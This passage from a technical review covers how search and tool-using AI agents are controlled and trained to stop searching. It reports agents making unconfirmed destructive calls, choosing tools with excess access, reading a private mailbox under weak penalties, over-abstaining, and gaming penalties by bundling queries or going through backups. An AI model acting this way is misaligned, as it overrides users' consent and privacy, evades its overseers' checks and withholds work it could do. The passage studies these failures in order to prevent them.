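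The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, has similar labels, including read-only and destructive. But under its specification, developers should not rely on them for security decisions. Kovalenko and Redchych also cite a survey of 98,291 tools, which found that such labels were common but too coarse to describe what a call does.

To find out whether small models use this knowledge, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on simulated office tasks. The untrained model made 94 destructive calls without the user's confirmation in 498 tasks, and training almost eliminated them. They then tested both versions on 547 online shopping tasks with tools that weren't in the training tasks. The untrained model made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls, such as paying for an order, and the trained one made 24. The trained model had apparently learned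 to ask before using particular tools, rather than before doing anything irreversible.

Adding the labels to the tool descriptions and varying the tools' names during training reduced the number of calls from 24 to 19, a difference that could be due to chance. The study tested no models above 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may use labels better.

Training did reduce the model's unnecessary calls to the unfamiliar tools, from 0.86 to 0.63 per task. So an agent can learn to make fewer calls without becoming more careful about the ones it makes.

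A read-only label is also too broad for search, because it covers both the shared folder and the colleague's mailbox. In Kovalenko and Redchych's system, each tool also declares which resources it reads and changes. A harness could use these declarations to allow reads from the contracts folder and refuse reads from the mailbox, whether or not the model distinguishes between them.

### When to block access instead

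Krakovna and colleagues note that a strict constraint works well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, but it is too rigid as a general rule against side effects. For example, an agent forbidden from doing anything irreversible can't make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs.

A hard access limit therefore suits the password file and the colleague's mailbox, because the designer can name both in advance. With only a fixed penalty, like the earlier one on the mailbox, the agent will still access them when the stakes are high enough.

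A penalty is more useful for choosing among permitted sources. Suppose the archive holds old contracts and customer complaints, and the assistant may read both. A ban on reading the complaints could prevent it from finding a contract misfiled among them, but a small penalty would lead it to search the contracts first.

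## Estimating at run time whether another search is worthwhile

The enforced five-failure rule made agents stop, but the right number of failures depended on the source. A controller could instead estimate, after each result, whether another search is worthwhile. Weitzman's rule requires three quantities: the value of the answer in hand, what another search might add, and the cost of that search. Researchers have built several controllers that estimate at least one of these, most of which leave the model's weights unchanged.

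### How likely the current answer is to be right

The simplest way to estimate a model's confidence in its answer is to prompt it for a rating. In *TASR*, Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues (2026) had models rate their confidence from 1 to 5 after each answer. The models gave a 5 in 96.5% of rounds, almost regardless of whether the answer was right.

The model's token probabilities were more informative. A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next, and the researchers measured the gap between the log probabilities of the two most likely tokens at the start of the answer. For one model, this gap averaged 6.71 when the answer was right and 3.96 when it was wrong. They used 100 questions with known answers to convert the gap into a probability of being right, separately for each round of reading because a model is right more often after reading more.

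The Training-Free Adaptive Stopping Rule (TASR) is a controller that works on a list of paragraphs that a search engine has ranked once. In each round, the model receives the next paragraph and answers again, up to five times. TASR stops when the model repeats its previous answer and the estimated probability that the answer is right is above 0.25.

In one run, the task was to give the title of a 1979 film of a Shakespeare play. After one paragraph, the model answered "Titus Andronicus" with an estimated probability of 0.30, which would have passed the threshold on its own. After the second, it switched to "The Tempest", with a probability of 0.81. After the third, it gave that title again, and TASR stopped with the right answer.

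Kieback and colleagues tested three models on two sets of questions and scored answers by their word overlap with the correct ones (F1, out of 100). TASR scored 57.4 with 3.13 rounds on average. Always stopping after three rounds scored 54.0, and always reading five scored 60.5. Most of the gain over three rounds came from one model, Gemma-4-31B. On one set of questions, TASR gave that model 4.10 rounds on average, so part of its gain came from reading more. In nine further tests with much larger collections, TASR beat three rounds by only 0.7 points for the same amount of searching, although a user wouldn't know in advance that three was the right number.

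The researchers also compared 381 stopping rules built from these and other signals. Adding a program that scores how relevant a paragraph is to the question lowered F1 by 4 to 14 points, because it stopped nearly every run after the first paragraph. A relevant paragraph may not support the model's answer.

TASR needs token probabilities, which some commercial services hide, and short answers that a program can compare exactly. Meeting its threshold of 0.25 justifies stopping reading but doesn't establish that the answer can be trusted. The office assistant would need a second, stricter test before reporting a renewal date, because TASR returns the model's last answer even if the model never settled on one.

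Stated confidence can still be useful after correction. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) compared a model's stated confidence with how often it was right and adjusted the confidence to match, which reduced the average gap between the two from 0.618 to 0.029. But this kind of adjustment can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gives them all the same rating. Kieback and colleagues got more varied ratings by asking for the confidence before the answer. The corrected ratings were a good signal for when to stop, but F1 after five rounds fell by more than 5 points.

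### From a probability to a decision

Ding and colleagues put the corrected probabilities into the agent's prompt and let it work out what to do. They first tried this on a variant of the Pandora's box problem. Exactly one of several boxes holds a prize worth 1, and the agent is given the probability that each box holds it. The agent can check a box or commit to one, which ends the game. Each check multiplies the final reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, so a correct choice after t checks is worth γᵗ.

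Their rule is to commit to the likeliest box if its probability exceeds γ, and otherwise to check it. Suppose the renewal date must be one of two dates, the one in the draft has a probability of 0.85, and one more document would settle which is right. If the answer would still be worth 0.95 after the delay, the office assistant should read the document. If the manager is in such a hurry that it would be worth only 0.80, the assistant should answer now.

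Committing is always right when the probability exceeds γ, since no reward after a check can be higher than γ. With more than two boxes, committing can also be better when the probability is below γ, because the agent may still be unsure after finding a box empty. For example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and γ = 0.6, committing is worth 0.5, while checking is worth at most 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.48.

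The model Qwen3-8B could work out the trade-off only when it had the probabilities and could reason before acting. In 100 games with three boxes, it followed the researchers' rule 94% of the time under those conditions, compared with 23% without the probabilities and 20% with the probabilities but no reasoning.

The gains were much smaller on realistic tasks. In one, the agent answered questions about obscure facts, either from memory or after a single search. Searching first is better if the chance of being right after a search, multiplied by γ, exceeds the chance of being right from memory. Over 1,000 questions, supplying the corrected probabilities raised the average reward from 0.283 to 0.293. The average was 0.226 when the agent never searched and 0.213 when it always did. The researchers set γ between 0.1 and 0.65, so searching reduced the value of a correct answer by at least 35%,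 far more than it usually would in practice.

In the other task, the agent had to load a data file without knowing its format. It could test one feature of the format at a time, or run its code and see whether it worked. A small separate model predicted the format from the file's name. With these predictions in the prompt, the average reward rose from 0.229 to 0.240. The agent had always run a test before its code, however small the penalty for a failed run, but with the predictions it sometimes ran the code straight away, and became more cautious as the penalty grew. Ding and colleagues also retrained the agent with the predictions in its prompt, which raised the reward to 0.268.

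### What later searches might add

*Stop-RAG* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2025) uses a small separate network to estimate whether another search would improve the answer, which the model's confidence in its current answer doesn't show. The network uses the question and the documents retrieved so far to estimate both the quality of an answer given now and the best quality the model could reach by continuing to search. The search stops when the first estimate exceeds the second by a margin that the researchers tune on other questions.

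To train the network, the researchers ran each question through ten rounds of search and scored the model's answer after each round. Suppose the first four scores were 0.4, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, and no later score rose above 0.6. A controller that looked only one step ahead would stop after the first round, because the next search makes the answer worse. This network learns that continuing can reach 0.7. However, the researchers could identify the best round only in hindsight, so training on it makes continuing look somewhat better than it is. Tuning the margin can partly correct for that.

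With Llama-3.1-8B as the model, Stop-RAG scored 1.1 to 2.6 F1 points higher than always running ten rounds. Park and colleagues counted rounds on two sets of questions, and Stop-RAG averaged 8.6 and 5.1. Asking the model itself when to stop led to an average of 7.6 and 5.0 rounds but hardly changed F1, so Stop-RAG's advantage came from choosing better moments to stop rather than from searching less. The gains were smaller in CoRAG, a search system whose model had been trained to expect a fixed number of rounds. On one set of questions, CoRAG scored 67.4 with Stop-RAG and 67.5 without it.

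Another way to judge the next search is by what the last few have added. Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, define the information utility of a search as

U = ρN + (1 − ρ)E

N is novelty, which is high when the new passages differ from those the agent has already retrieved. E is effectiveness, which measures how much the new passages raised the model's probability for the correct answer. Both run from about 0 to 1, and ρ sets their relative weight.

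If U stays below a threshold for a set number of searches in a row, the controller inserts the message "Stop searching" into the conversation. Suppose ρ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 and the set number of searches is two. The office assistant's second and third searches of the shared folder have novelties of 0.3 and 0.2, and neither search makes the right date more likely. Their utilities are 0.15 and 0.10, both below the threshold, so the controller ends the search.

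The controller can also send the opposite message, telling the agent to search once more. It can do this only once, and only if the agent tries to answer when its recent searches all had high utility but the model still gives the correct answer too low a score.

This controller requires the correct answer, so an ordinary harness can't use it. Xiong and colleagues used it only in training, which changed the agent's weights, and gradually withdrew it so that the finished agent decides without it. They also tried a version that replaced the correct answer with shifts in the model's own beliefs and drops in its uncertainty. That version still did better than Search-R1, and such a signal could in principle work at run time.

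The finished agent, built on a 3-billion-parameter model, seems to have learned good stopping points on average. It answered 53.3% of one set of questions correctly, compared with 51.8% when forced to search once more and 40.1% when its last search was taken away. Xiong and colleagues also found that novelty dropped sharply after the first search, while later searches still made the correct answer more likely, so a controller that relied on novelty alone might stop too soon.

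### Why a relevance score needs a cost

Search systems usually rank sources by relevance, but a ranking doesn't determine how many of them an agent should use. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tools. The first has a relevance score of 0.8 and costs 4 units, and the second scores 0.5 and costs 1. If each unit of cost reduces a tool's value by 0.3, the first tool is worth 0.8 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.4 and the second is worth 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.2. The agent should use only the second tool, but any relevance cutoff that includes it also includes the first.

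Relevance can also be misleading when tools are useful only together. If a task needs a customer's record and an order's record, neither helps until the agent has both.

CAM-DF, the controller in the paper, takes a ranked list of tools and decides how far down the list to give the agent access, before the agent has called any of them. The payoff is 1 if the selected tools include every tool the task needs, minus the total cost of the selected tools. Using tasks whose required tools they knew, the researchers trained CAM-DF to predict whether stopping at a given point gives at least as high a payoff as stopping at the best point further down. Training gave more weight to errors that would lose more payoff.

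The table shows average payoffs on 67 customer-service tasks, first with equal costs for all tools and then with widely varying costs.

| Method | Equal costs | Varying costs |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of tools for every task | 0.277 | 0.196 |
| Cutoff on relevance | 0.376 | 0.267 |
| Cutoff on relevance divided by cost | 0.376 | 0.273 |
| CAM-DF | 0.400 | 0.298 |
| Best possible stopping point | 0.513 | 0.419 |

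CAM-DF clearly beat a fixed number of tools, but its lead over the two cutoffs could be due to chance. On 639 office tasks with varying costs, it beat the cutoff based on relevance divided by cost by a small but statistically clear margin (0.660 against 0.644). On 28 airline tasks, it did slightly worse than that cutoff.

Feng and colleagues also ran live agents on the customer-service tasks. With CAM-DF, the agents had access to an average of 4.4 of the seven lookup tools and completed 67% of tasks, compared with 58% when they had all seven. The difference in success could be due to chance. Having fewer lookup tools can keep private records out of the agents' reach, but CAM-DF didn't limit what they could alter, because they kept every tool that changes records.

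CAM-DF can't respond to what the agent finds, so it doesn't add another tool if the first lookup fails. It also depends on accurate labels showing which tools past tasks needed. It kept its advantage when about 5% of those labels were wrong, but at 10% it did worse than a simpler method.

### Asking for help or waiting for evidence

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, models an agent that can hand its task to a stronger model partway through. Let b be the agent's estimated chance of getting the answer right and q the helper's. A wrong answer costs L, asking for help costs h, and each of the n remaining steps costs k. Asking now is better than finishing alone if

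h + (1 − q)L < nk + (1 − b)L

which means that the agent should ask when b is below q − (h − nk)/L. It asks more readily when the helper is reliable, mistakes are expensive or much work remains.

This comparison leaves out a third choice, which is to continue for one more step and then decide. Suppose a wrong renewal date means a loss of 1 for the manager. Asking the colleague means a loss of 0.15, and he gives the right date 95% of the time. The office assistant is 70% sure of the draft's date, so answering now has an expected loss of 0.30 and asking has an expected loss of 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, which makes asking look better.

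But suppose the assistant can first search again, at a loss of 0.02. There is a 70% chance that the result supports the draft and raises the assistant's confidence to 94%, and a 30% chance that it casts doubt on the draft and lowers confidence to 14%. In the first case the assistant answers, with an expected loss of 0.06. In the second it asks, with a loss of 0.20. The expected loss of searching first is 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.122, which is less than the 0.20 from asking immediately. The search helps because its result can change what the assistant does, even though the assistant's average confidence stays at 0.7 × 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.70.

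In Shaikh's simulation, the helper was right 90% of the time. With a rule that left out the value of waiting, the agent handed 68% of tasks to the helper, most of them at the first step, and reached 93.4% accuracy. With a rule that included the value of waiting, it handed over 40% and reached 96.0%, at a lower cost. Under this second rule, the agent asked for help early only when its confidence of succeeding was below 8%. The threshold rose to 75% at the last step, when no more evidence could arrive.

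Shaikh also proved that if the agent uses the formula above to choose between asking and finishing alone, the average extra cost from bad estimates at that step is at most L times the average error in b. Confident mistakes are the most damaging. When the simulation made 30% of failing runs look like successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent asked for help less often.

Shaikh tested a model of 1.5 billion parameters and one of 7 billion on 257 programming tasks. The smaller model alone solved 62.3% of them, and the larger alone solved 80.9%. Shaikh then estimated the smaller model's chance of success from its token probabilities as it wrote, and handed the task to the larger model when the estimate fell below a fixed level. This solved 74.7% of the tasks with about as many tokens as the smaller model used alone. Letting the smaller model finish before deciding took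 41% more tokens for about the same accuracy. The savings depend on prices, because a token from the larger model normally costs more. Because the level was fixed, the test also didn't measure the value of waiting.

The larger model failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one got wrong, so its help was least reliable on the tasks where the agent needed it. Asking a colleague about a signed contract they have never seen would be similarly unreliable.

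### Comparing the signals

| Signal | Cost of using it | Evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed count | None | Three rounds nearly matched TASR on large collections | Searches too much on easy questions and too little on hard ones |
| Model's own confidence | Token probabilities or an extra question, plus known answers for correction | Kieback and colleagues gained 3.4 points over three rounds on small collections and 0.7 on large ones | Stops on a confident wrong answer |
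| Novelty of results | A comparison with earlier results | Overlap between paragraphs did not clearly beat three rounds | Treats new but irrelevant material as progress |
| Learned value of continuing | Full runs on questions with known answers, plus a separate network | Park and colleagues gained 1.1–2.6 points in one search system and less in another | May not carry over to a different search system |

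These controllers mostly don't account for side effects. TASR and Stop-RAG don't explicitly penalize searches. Stop-RAG continues as long as another search is expected to improve the answer, and it stops early only because irrelevant documents can make an answer worse. Calibrate-Then-Act and Shaikh's method penalize further work, but the penalties in their experiments cover only computation, delay and wrong answers. Feng and colleagues mention privacy as a drawback of giving an agent more tools, but they set their penalties by hand, mainly to reflect the resources each lookup uses. None of the experiments tested whether a controller keeps an agent out of private data.

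Adding a privacy penalty wouldn't always fix this. The discount in Calibrate-Then-Act, like the earlier penalty on the mailbox, wouldn't stop an office assistant whose other searches had failed, because an assistant with no answer has no reward to lose, however heavy the discount. Novelty can make the problem worse, because nearly every message in the mailbox is new to the assistant. With a novelty of 0.9 and ρ at 0.5, each useless message has a utility of 0.45, which is above the stopping threshold of 0.2 in the earlier example.

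CAM-DF subtracts penalties instead, so a large enough penalty on the mailbox can outweigh any benefit. But it can only cut off the end of the ranked list. If the mailbox ranks second and the archive third, CAM-DF can't give the assistant the archive without the mailbox unless the harness removes the mailbox first.

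## Training agents to stop at the right point

Instead of relying on a controller, developers can train the model to stop at better points. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the choices in high-reward attempts more likely. What the agent learns about stopping therefore depends on what the program rewards.

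### What a reward for correct answers leaves out

Developers train most leading search agents on their final answers alone, according to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026). The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whether the agent searched twice or five times, so an extra search doesn't lower it.

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each question several times. Lin and colleagues explain how it scores each attempt against the others in its group:

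A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's reward. If four of eight attempts are right, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right attempt scores +1 and each wrong one scores −1. Training then makes everything in the right attempts more likely, including searches that contributed nothing. If all eight are right, they score the same, so training does not favor the shortest.

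If searching is never penalized in training, the agent learns to search by default, because searching often helps. *SAAS* trained a model this way, and the share of attempts without a search fell almost to zero within 50 training steps. The finished models searched on every question they could have answered from memory.

The same reward encourages guessing. On a question that has an answer, abstaining and answering wrongly both earn 0, so a guess with any chance of being right is the better choice.

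### Rewards that pay for more searching

Some researchers have rewarded agents for searching more, because a search engine may return the right document for a hard question only after the agent rewords its query several times. An agent that always stops after the first query never reaches a later one that would have worked, so it can't learn to persist. A low search limit also makes agents miss answers, as the earlier estimate for a cap of 20 search steps showed.

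*ReZero* (Dao and Le, 2025) rewarded a small model for each search after its first, as long as it finished with a complete answer, whether or not that answer was right. An office assistant trained this way could get a higher reward for searching a folder six times and reporting a wrong date than for reporting the same wrong date immediately. On questions about the Apollo 3 mission, the model's accuracy peaked at 46.88%, compared with 25.00% for a model trained without the extra reward. The test was very small, as these figures correspond to 15 and 8 right answers out of 32. Both models' accuracy fell to 0% as training continued.

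In *Pangu DeepDiver*, Shi, Tan and colleagues (2025) rewarded searching only when every attempt at a question without a search failed and at least one with a search succeeded. Each successful attempt then received an extra reward of 1.0. This stage of training raised one model's average from 1.85 to 2.51 rounds of searching per question, and its accuracy on difficult web questions from 27.9% to 37.6%. The same stage also rewarded right answers, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the bonus contributed.

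The trained model searched only slightly more on harder questions, averaging 2.60 rounds compared with 2.34 on easier ones. A model trained to imitate a stronger one averaged 1.83 rounds on harder questions and 1.62 on easier ones, so the main change was more searching on both kinds of question.

Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, trained an agent for search engines whose results change a lot with small changes in wording. They gave it a bonus of

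R × min(0.005N, 0.15)

where R is the reward for the answer and N is the number of tool calls. A fully correct answer earns 0.9, so ten calls add 0.045, and 30 or more add 0.135. A wrong answer earns no bonus. A separate penalty for repetition makes it harder to collect the bonus by doing the same thing over and over.

Their agent answered 59.8% of questions correctly on one benchmark, up from 51.1% before training, and gained 3.9 and 2.1 points on two others. Their controlled comparisons varied how much text the model kept in context, so the bonus's contribution is unclear. In one analysis, the agent averaged about 55 tool calls, well beyond the 30 at which the bonus stops growing and extra calls again have no effect on the reward.

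*WebSeer* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent with a reward that shrinks with each answer it submits. The agent can submit an answer, see its score and try again. The reward is r × α^T, where r is the score of the answer, T is the number of submissions and α is at most 1. If α is 0.9, a right answer earns 0.9 on the first submission and about 0.73 on the third. The number of searches doesn't affect the reward, so the agent has a reason to check further before it submits.

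Before training, the agent typically made about three tool calls per question. After training on long example trajectories, it most often made about ten and sometimes up to 50. Reinforcement learning then reduced most runs to between five and eight. But longer searches consistently improved accuracy only in the largest of three models. After training on the examples, the 14-billion-parameter model went from 3.6 to 13.4 calls per question on HotpotQA, and its accuracy rose from 62.9% to 68.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 3.0 to 9.2 calls, but its accuracy fell from 52.0% to 46.1%. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 3.5 points on HotpotQA but rose by 8.1 on SimpleQA.

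### Charging only for surplus searches

*SAAS* takes the opposite approach and penalizes searches, but only unnecessary ones. To identify these, the current model attempts each training question eight times, four times without search and four times with it.

| Result of the eight attempts | Label | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| At least two right without search | No search needed | 0.05 per search |
| None right without search, at least one right with it | Search needed | 0.05 per search beyond the fewest in any right attempt |
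| Anything else | Undetermined | None |

The search penalty applies only when the answer is completely right. Without this condition, a wrong answer after five searches would receive a lower reward than a wrong answer after none, and the agent could improve its reward by giving up early on hard questions.

Suppose the agent can make at most five searches, as in the experiments. The table shows what it earns in four cases.

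| Question | Searches | Answer | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two searches suffice | 2 | Right | 0 | 1.00 |
| Two searches suffice | 5 | Right | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| No search needed | 5 | Right | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Either | 5 | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

The penalty determines how much a search must improve the agent's chance of being right to be worth making. If the agent has a 0.70 chance of being right from memory, a search on a question labeled as needing none is worth making only if it raises that chance above about 0.74, because 0.74 × 0.95 is roughly 0.70. That threshold may be reasonable for a quiz question but too high for a renewal date, where a wrong answer could make a manager miss her notice period.

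Even a small penalty can have a large effect on training. If four attempts are all correct but two of them used three extra searches, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.85 and 0.85. GRPO normalizes these to +1 and −1, the same gap as if two answers were correct and two were incorrect.

The researchers introduced the penalty in a second stage, after the agent had stopped improving on rewards based only on its answers. When they applied it from the start, average accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%. A fixed penalty for every search did worse still, and training collapsed after about 250 steps as the agent avoided searches it needed.

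They also updated the labels throughout training, because the model learned to answer more questions from memory. At step 100, it could answer 12.7% of questions without searching, and by step 300 it could answer 24.3%. With labels fixed before training, average accuracy was 42.8%.

The table compares the method with GRPO training on answers alone, averaged over seven sets of questions.

| Model | Accuracy, answers alone (%) | Accuracy, *SAAS* (%) | Searches, answers alone | Searches, *SAAS* |
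|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5 | 45.8 | 2.26 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2 | 48.7 | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6 | 52.8 | 2.21 | 1.25 |

The method cut searches by 43–67% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy barely changed on questions about a single fact, but it fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points on three of the four question sets that require combining several facts. This suggests the agent learned to stop too soon on some of the questions that most needed searching.

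Random error in the labels may contribute to this. A model that answers a question correctly from memory 30% of the time will still get at least two of four attempts right about 35% of the time. The penalty will then discourage searching on a question that the model usually gets wrong without search. The lowest number of searches among the correct attempts can also be misleading, because the model may have guessed correctly after a single search in one of them.

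### When there is nothing to find

If the penalty applies only to right answers, it doesn't discourage long, fruitless searches on questions that have no answer when the program doesn't accept abstention. Every attempt then counts as wrong, so the agent earns 0 whether it stops after one search or five. These searches are among those that most need a limit, since access to search made most models in the OverSearchQA study less likely to abstain.

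Counting abstention as a right answer partly fixes this. If the model abstains after two searches in one attempt and after five in another, the attempts earn 1 and 0.85. But if the model often abstains without searching, the method will label the question as needing no search. That label is appropriate for a question about the winner of the 2030 World Cup but wrong for one about a missing contract, because the office assistant can't know that the folder lacks a signed copy until it has looked.

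*EchoSpec* (2026) rewards abstention in more detail. A right answer earns 1, and so does abstaining when there is no answer. Abstaining when there is one earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ. If the agent has found the evidence and has a probability p of being right, answering is better than abstaining when

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1 the agent should answer if it is more than 50% sure, and with λ = 4 if it is more than 80% sure. If the question might have no answer, the agent should be even more sure before answering, because abstaining may then earn 1. A right answer earns less than 1 when the retrieved documents don't contain the evidence for it, so the date from an unsigned draft would earn less even if it was correct.

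A badly scaled reward can make an agent abstain far too often. With a wrong-answer penalty of λ = 0.1 and the usual GRPO scoring, the model in *EchoSpec* was abstaining on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps. The cause may be that GRPO subtracts the mean reward for each question and then divides by the standard deviation. If half the attempts at a question are wrong and the rest abstain, the rewards of −0.1 and 0 become −1 and +1, which pushes the agent towards abstaining as strongly as it would be pushed towards a right answer. Leaving out the division keeps the penalty at its intended size.

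*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) instead gives abstention a fixed reward, which developers can raise to make the model give up more often. *BAPO* (2026) rewards "I don't know" only if no attempt in the group was right, and sometimes turns this reward off so that the agent doesn't overuse that response. However, every attempt at a hard question can fail by chance. If each has a 10% chance of success, eight attempts will all fail about 43% of the time, and the agent will then learn to give up on a question it could have answered.

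### Learning from pairs of trajectories

A reward for a whole attempt doesn't identify when the agent should have stopped. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu et al., 2025) instead trains a model on examples that label a particular moment "terminate" or "continue". A model trained only on examples from successful runs may learn to stop whenever a conversation gets long. *CaRT* therefore uses counterfactual pairs, two trajectories that differ as little as possible but call for opposite decisions.

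For the office assistant, one trajectory might contain five searches of the shared folder, the last of which finds the signed contract, and would be labeled "terminate". The other would have the same first four searches, but the fifth would find an invoice from the same supplier, so it would be labeled "continue". Both trajectories are the same length, so the model has to learn from what the last search found.

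The main experiment used simulated doctor-patient conversations based on 1,233 diagnosis problems. After each patient's reply, another model attempted a diagnosis so the researchers could measure how much the reply had helped. They labeled a point "terminate" if the reply raised the success rate by at least 50%. They then replaced only the last question and reply with a pair that left the success rate below 30%, and labeled the result "continue". GPT-4o wrote a reason for each decision, and the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the trajectories, reasons and labels.

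This model made more correct diagnoses than a rule that always stopped after the model's average number of questions. The comparison tests whether the model picks better moments to stop, not just a better average length. The same model without this training, and a version trained on ordinary examples, did about as well as stopping after a fixed number of questions. On 200 problems in dermatology, a specialty set aside for testing, this model's lead over the rule was smaller, and the other two did worse than the rule.

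In three example conversations, the version trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. The version trained on pairs stopped mainly when the decisive information arrived.

The pairs contributed more than the written reasons. Adding reasons improved the diagnosis results, but in a separate test on 102 conversations, the model chose correctly less often with reasons (66.3%) than without them (84.9%). A simple classifier that used the model's internal activity did better with reasons (77.4% against 64.5%), but the researchers tested it on only about 31 conversations.

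Liu, Qu and colleagues also taught a model with 1.7 billion parameters when to stop thinking about mathematics problems. On 2025 AIME competition problems, it got more right answers with fewer tokens than it did without this training. Changing one step of a solution rarely changed the outcome, so they used an earlier point in the same solution as the "continue" example. Those examples are shorter than the "stop" examples they are paired with, so length could still have helped the model choose.

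The method needs questions with known answers, and its labels reflect only whether the agent could already succeed, not the burden of asking another question. In the medical experiment, the researchers followed this training with reinforcement learning that gave a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, and conversations tended to get longer.

### Adding side effects to the reward

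None of these rewards depends on where the agent searches. The *SAAS* penalty lowers the reward by at most 0.05 whether the agent looks in the colleague's mailbox or the shared folder. Like the earlier penalty for time, it can therefore favor a harmful shortcut.

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, tested a reward that does include access. They defined how much access was sufficient for each of 1,500 simulated training tasks. A program checks every action before it runs and again from its effects, looking at six kinds of risk, such as changing data or reading secrets. Only access beyond what the task needs counts against the agent. An attempt that the program blocks also counts, because the agent still tried. The main terms of the reward are

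R = 0.60S + 0.20E + 0.10H − 0.20P − 0.12F − 0.75B

where S is success at the task, E is sufficient evidence, H is a correct request for human help, P is excess access, F is forbidden reading and B is the severity of blocked actions. Smaller terms penalize loops and malformed actions.

After training, a model with 4 billion parameters was tested several times on each of 500 other tasks. The share of runs that completed the task without excess access rose from 64.36% before training to 98.48%. Most of that gain came from greater competence. Of the 988 additional safe runs, the original model would have failed the task in about 879 and completed it with excess access in 109. But the share of completed runs with excess access also fell, from about 6.6% to 0.8%. These results come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, the other two reached about 86% and the best one 97.6%.

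The definition of success matters more than the size of the penalty. Suppose the only way to find the renewal date is to read the mailbox, and doing so makes both P and F equal to 1. If the program counted finding the date as success, the office assistant would earn 0.60 + 0.20 − 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.48 by reading the mailbox, but only 0.10 by correctly asking for help. Tu and Tu avoid this problem by including tasks in which the agent succeeds only if it asks for help and gives evidence that it needs it.

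Agents also need practice with tools that fail. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents six tools for each of 544 tasks. Any of the six could do the job, but three had more access than necessary. The researchers made the other three fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. GPT-5.2 chose a tool with excess access immediately in 5 tasks and after trying one limited tool in 13. In another 35, it did so after trying two, although the third limited tool was still available. General safety training didn't reliably prevent agents from choosing tools with excess access, but training them to prefer limited tools substantially reduced how often they did.

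In those tests, a limited tool could always do the job once the temporary error had passed, so the results don't show whether an agent would stop if every permitted source had failed permanently.

### A combined training recipe

Developers could combine these methods to train an agent that stops both when it has enough evidence and when it has no permitted way to continue.

| Part of the training | Status |
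|---|---|
| Reward right answers first, then charge for surplus searches | Tested in *SAAS* |
| Reward abstention when there is no answer | Tested in *EchoSpec* |
| Reward "not found" only if the agent has checked the permitted sources | Proposal |
| Penalize access beyond the task, whether or not the answer is right | Tested by Tu and Tu |
| Teach the moment to stop with paired trajectories | Tested in *CaRT* for diagnosis and mathematics |
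| Use pairs in which an obstacle should end the search | Proposal |
| Combine all of these | Proposal |

The paired trajectories could teach the assistant to distinguish an obstacle that calls for another try from one that should end the search. The two trajectories would be identical until the last result. In one, the archive returns a connection error, and the assistant should retry. In the other, the archive rejects the assistant's login, and the assistant should report that it couldn't search the archive.

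A "not found" report should earn the full reward only if it accurately states what the agent searched. The training program stores where it hid the contract, or that it left the contract out, and the trajectory records which sources the agent opened. The program can therefore give the full reward to "I found no signed copy in the shared folder, and I couldn't log in to the archive" and none to "No signed copy exists".

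Unlike the deduction for searches, the penalty for unauthorized access has to apply to wrong answers too. Otherwise, an agent that read the mailbox, found nothing and answered wrongly would not be penalized for the access. If rewards run from −1 for a wrong answer to 1 for a right one, unauthorized access can raise the reward by at most 2, so a penalty above 2 outweighs any gain in a single run. If the program detects only half of the violations, the penalty has to be above 4. Training also needs tasks in which the user permits a search of the mailbox, or the agent may learn never to open one.

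### Gaming the reward and moving to new tools

An agent may find ways to reduce a penalty without changing the behavior the penalty is meant to discourage. In Shi and colleagues' system, one round of searching can contain up to five queries, so penalizing each round would encourage the agent to put more queries into each one. An agent that can run code could read an entire folder in one tool call, so counting the documents it opens would be harder to evade than counting its calls. If a program checks only for attempts to open the mailbox, the agent could learn to reach the same messages through a backup. Tu and Tu's second check, which is based on what an action did, offers some protection against this.

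Good stopping habits may also not carry over to new tools. The *SAAS* models were trained and tested on the same collection of Wikipedia articles, where one search is often enough. An agent that learned how much to search there could stop too soon in a poorly indexed archive.

A model that learns to search a lot in training can keep doing so on questions that don't need it. Shi and colleagues trained their model on Chinese web questions and then tested it in English. On HotpotQA, it made 10.4 queries per question and answered 58.4% correctly, while a model trained on Wikipedia questions made 2.3 queries and answered 57.9% correctly. On harder web questions, the extra searching helped, and their model scored 26.1% to the other model's 13.7%.

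The evidence on restraint is also mixed. On types of task that weren't in its training, Tu and Tu's best model completed all 1,020 runs without excess access, compared with 689 for the original model. But those tasks used the same simulated environment and checks as the training. In Kovalenko and Redchych's shopping tests, which used tools that weren't in the training, training reduced unnecessary calls but increased unconfirmed destructive ones. A developer who gives a trained agent a new tool therefore needs to retest how long it searches and what it opens, and to keep the mailbox blocked in the harness in the meantime.

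## Testing whether an agent's stopping is calibrated

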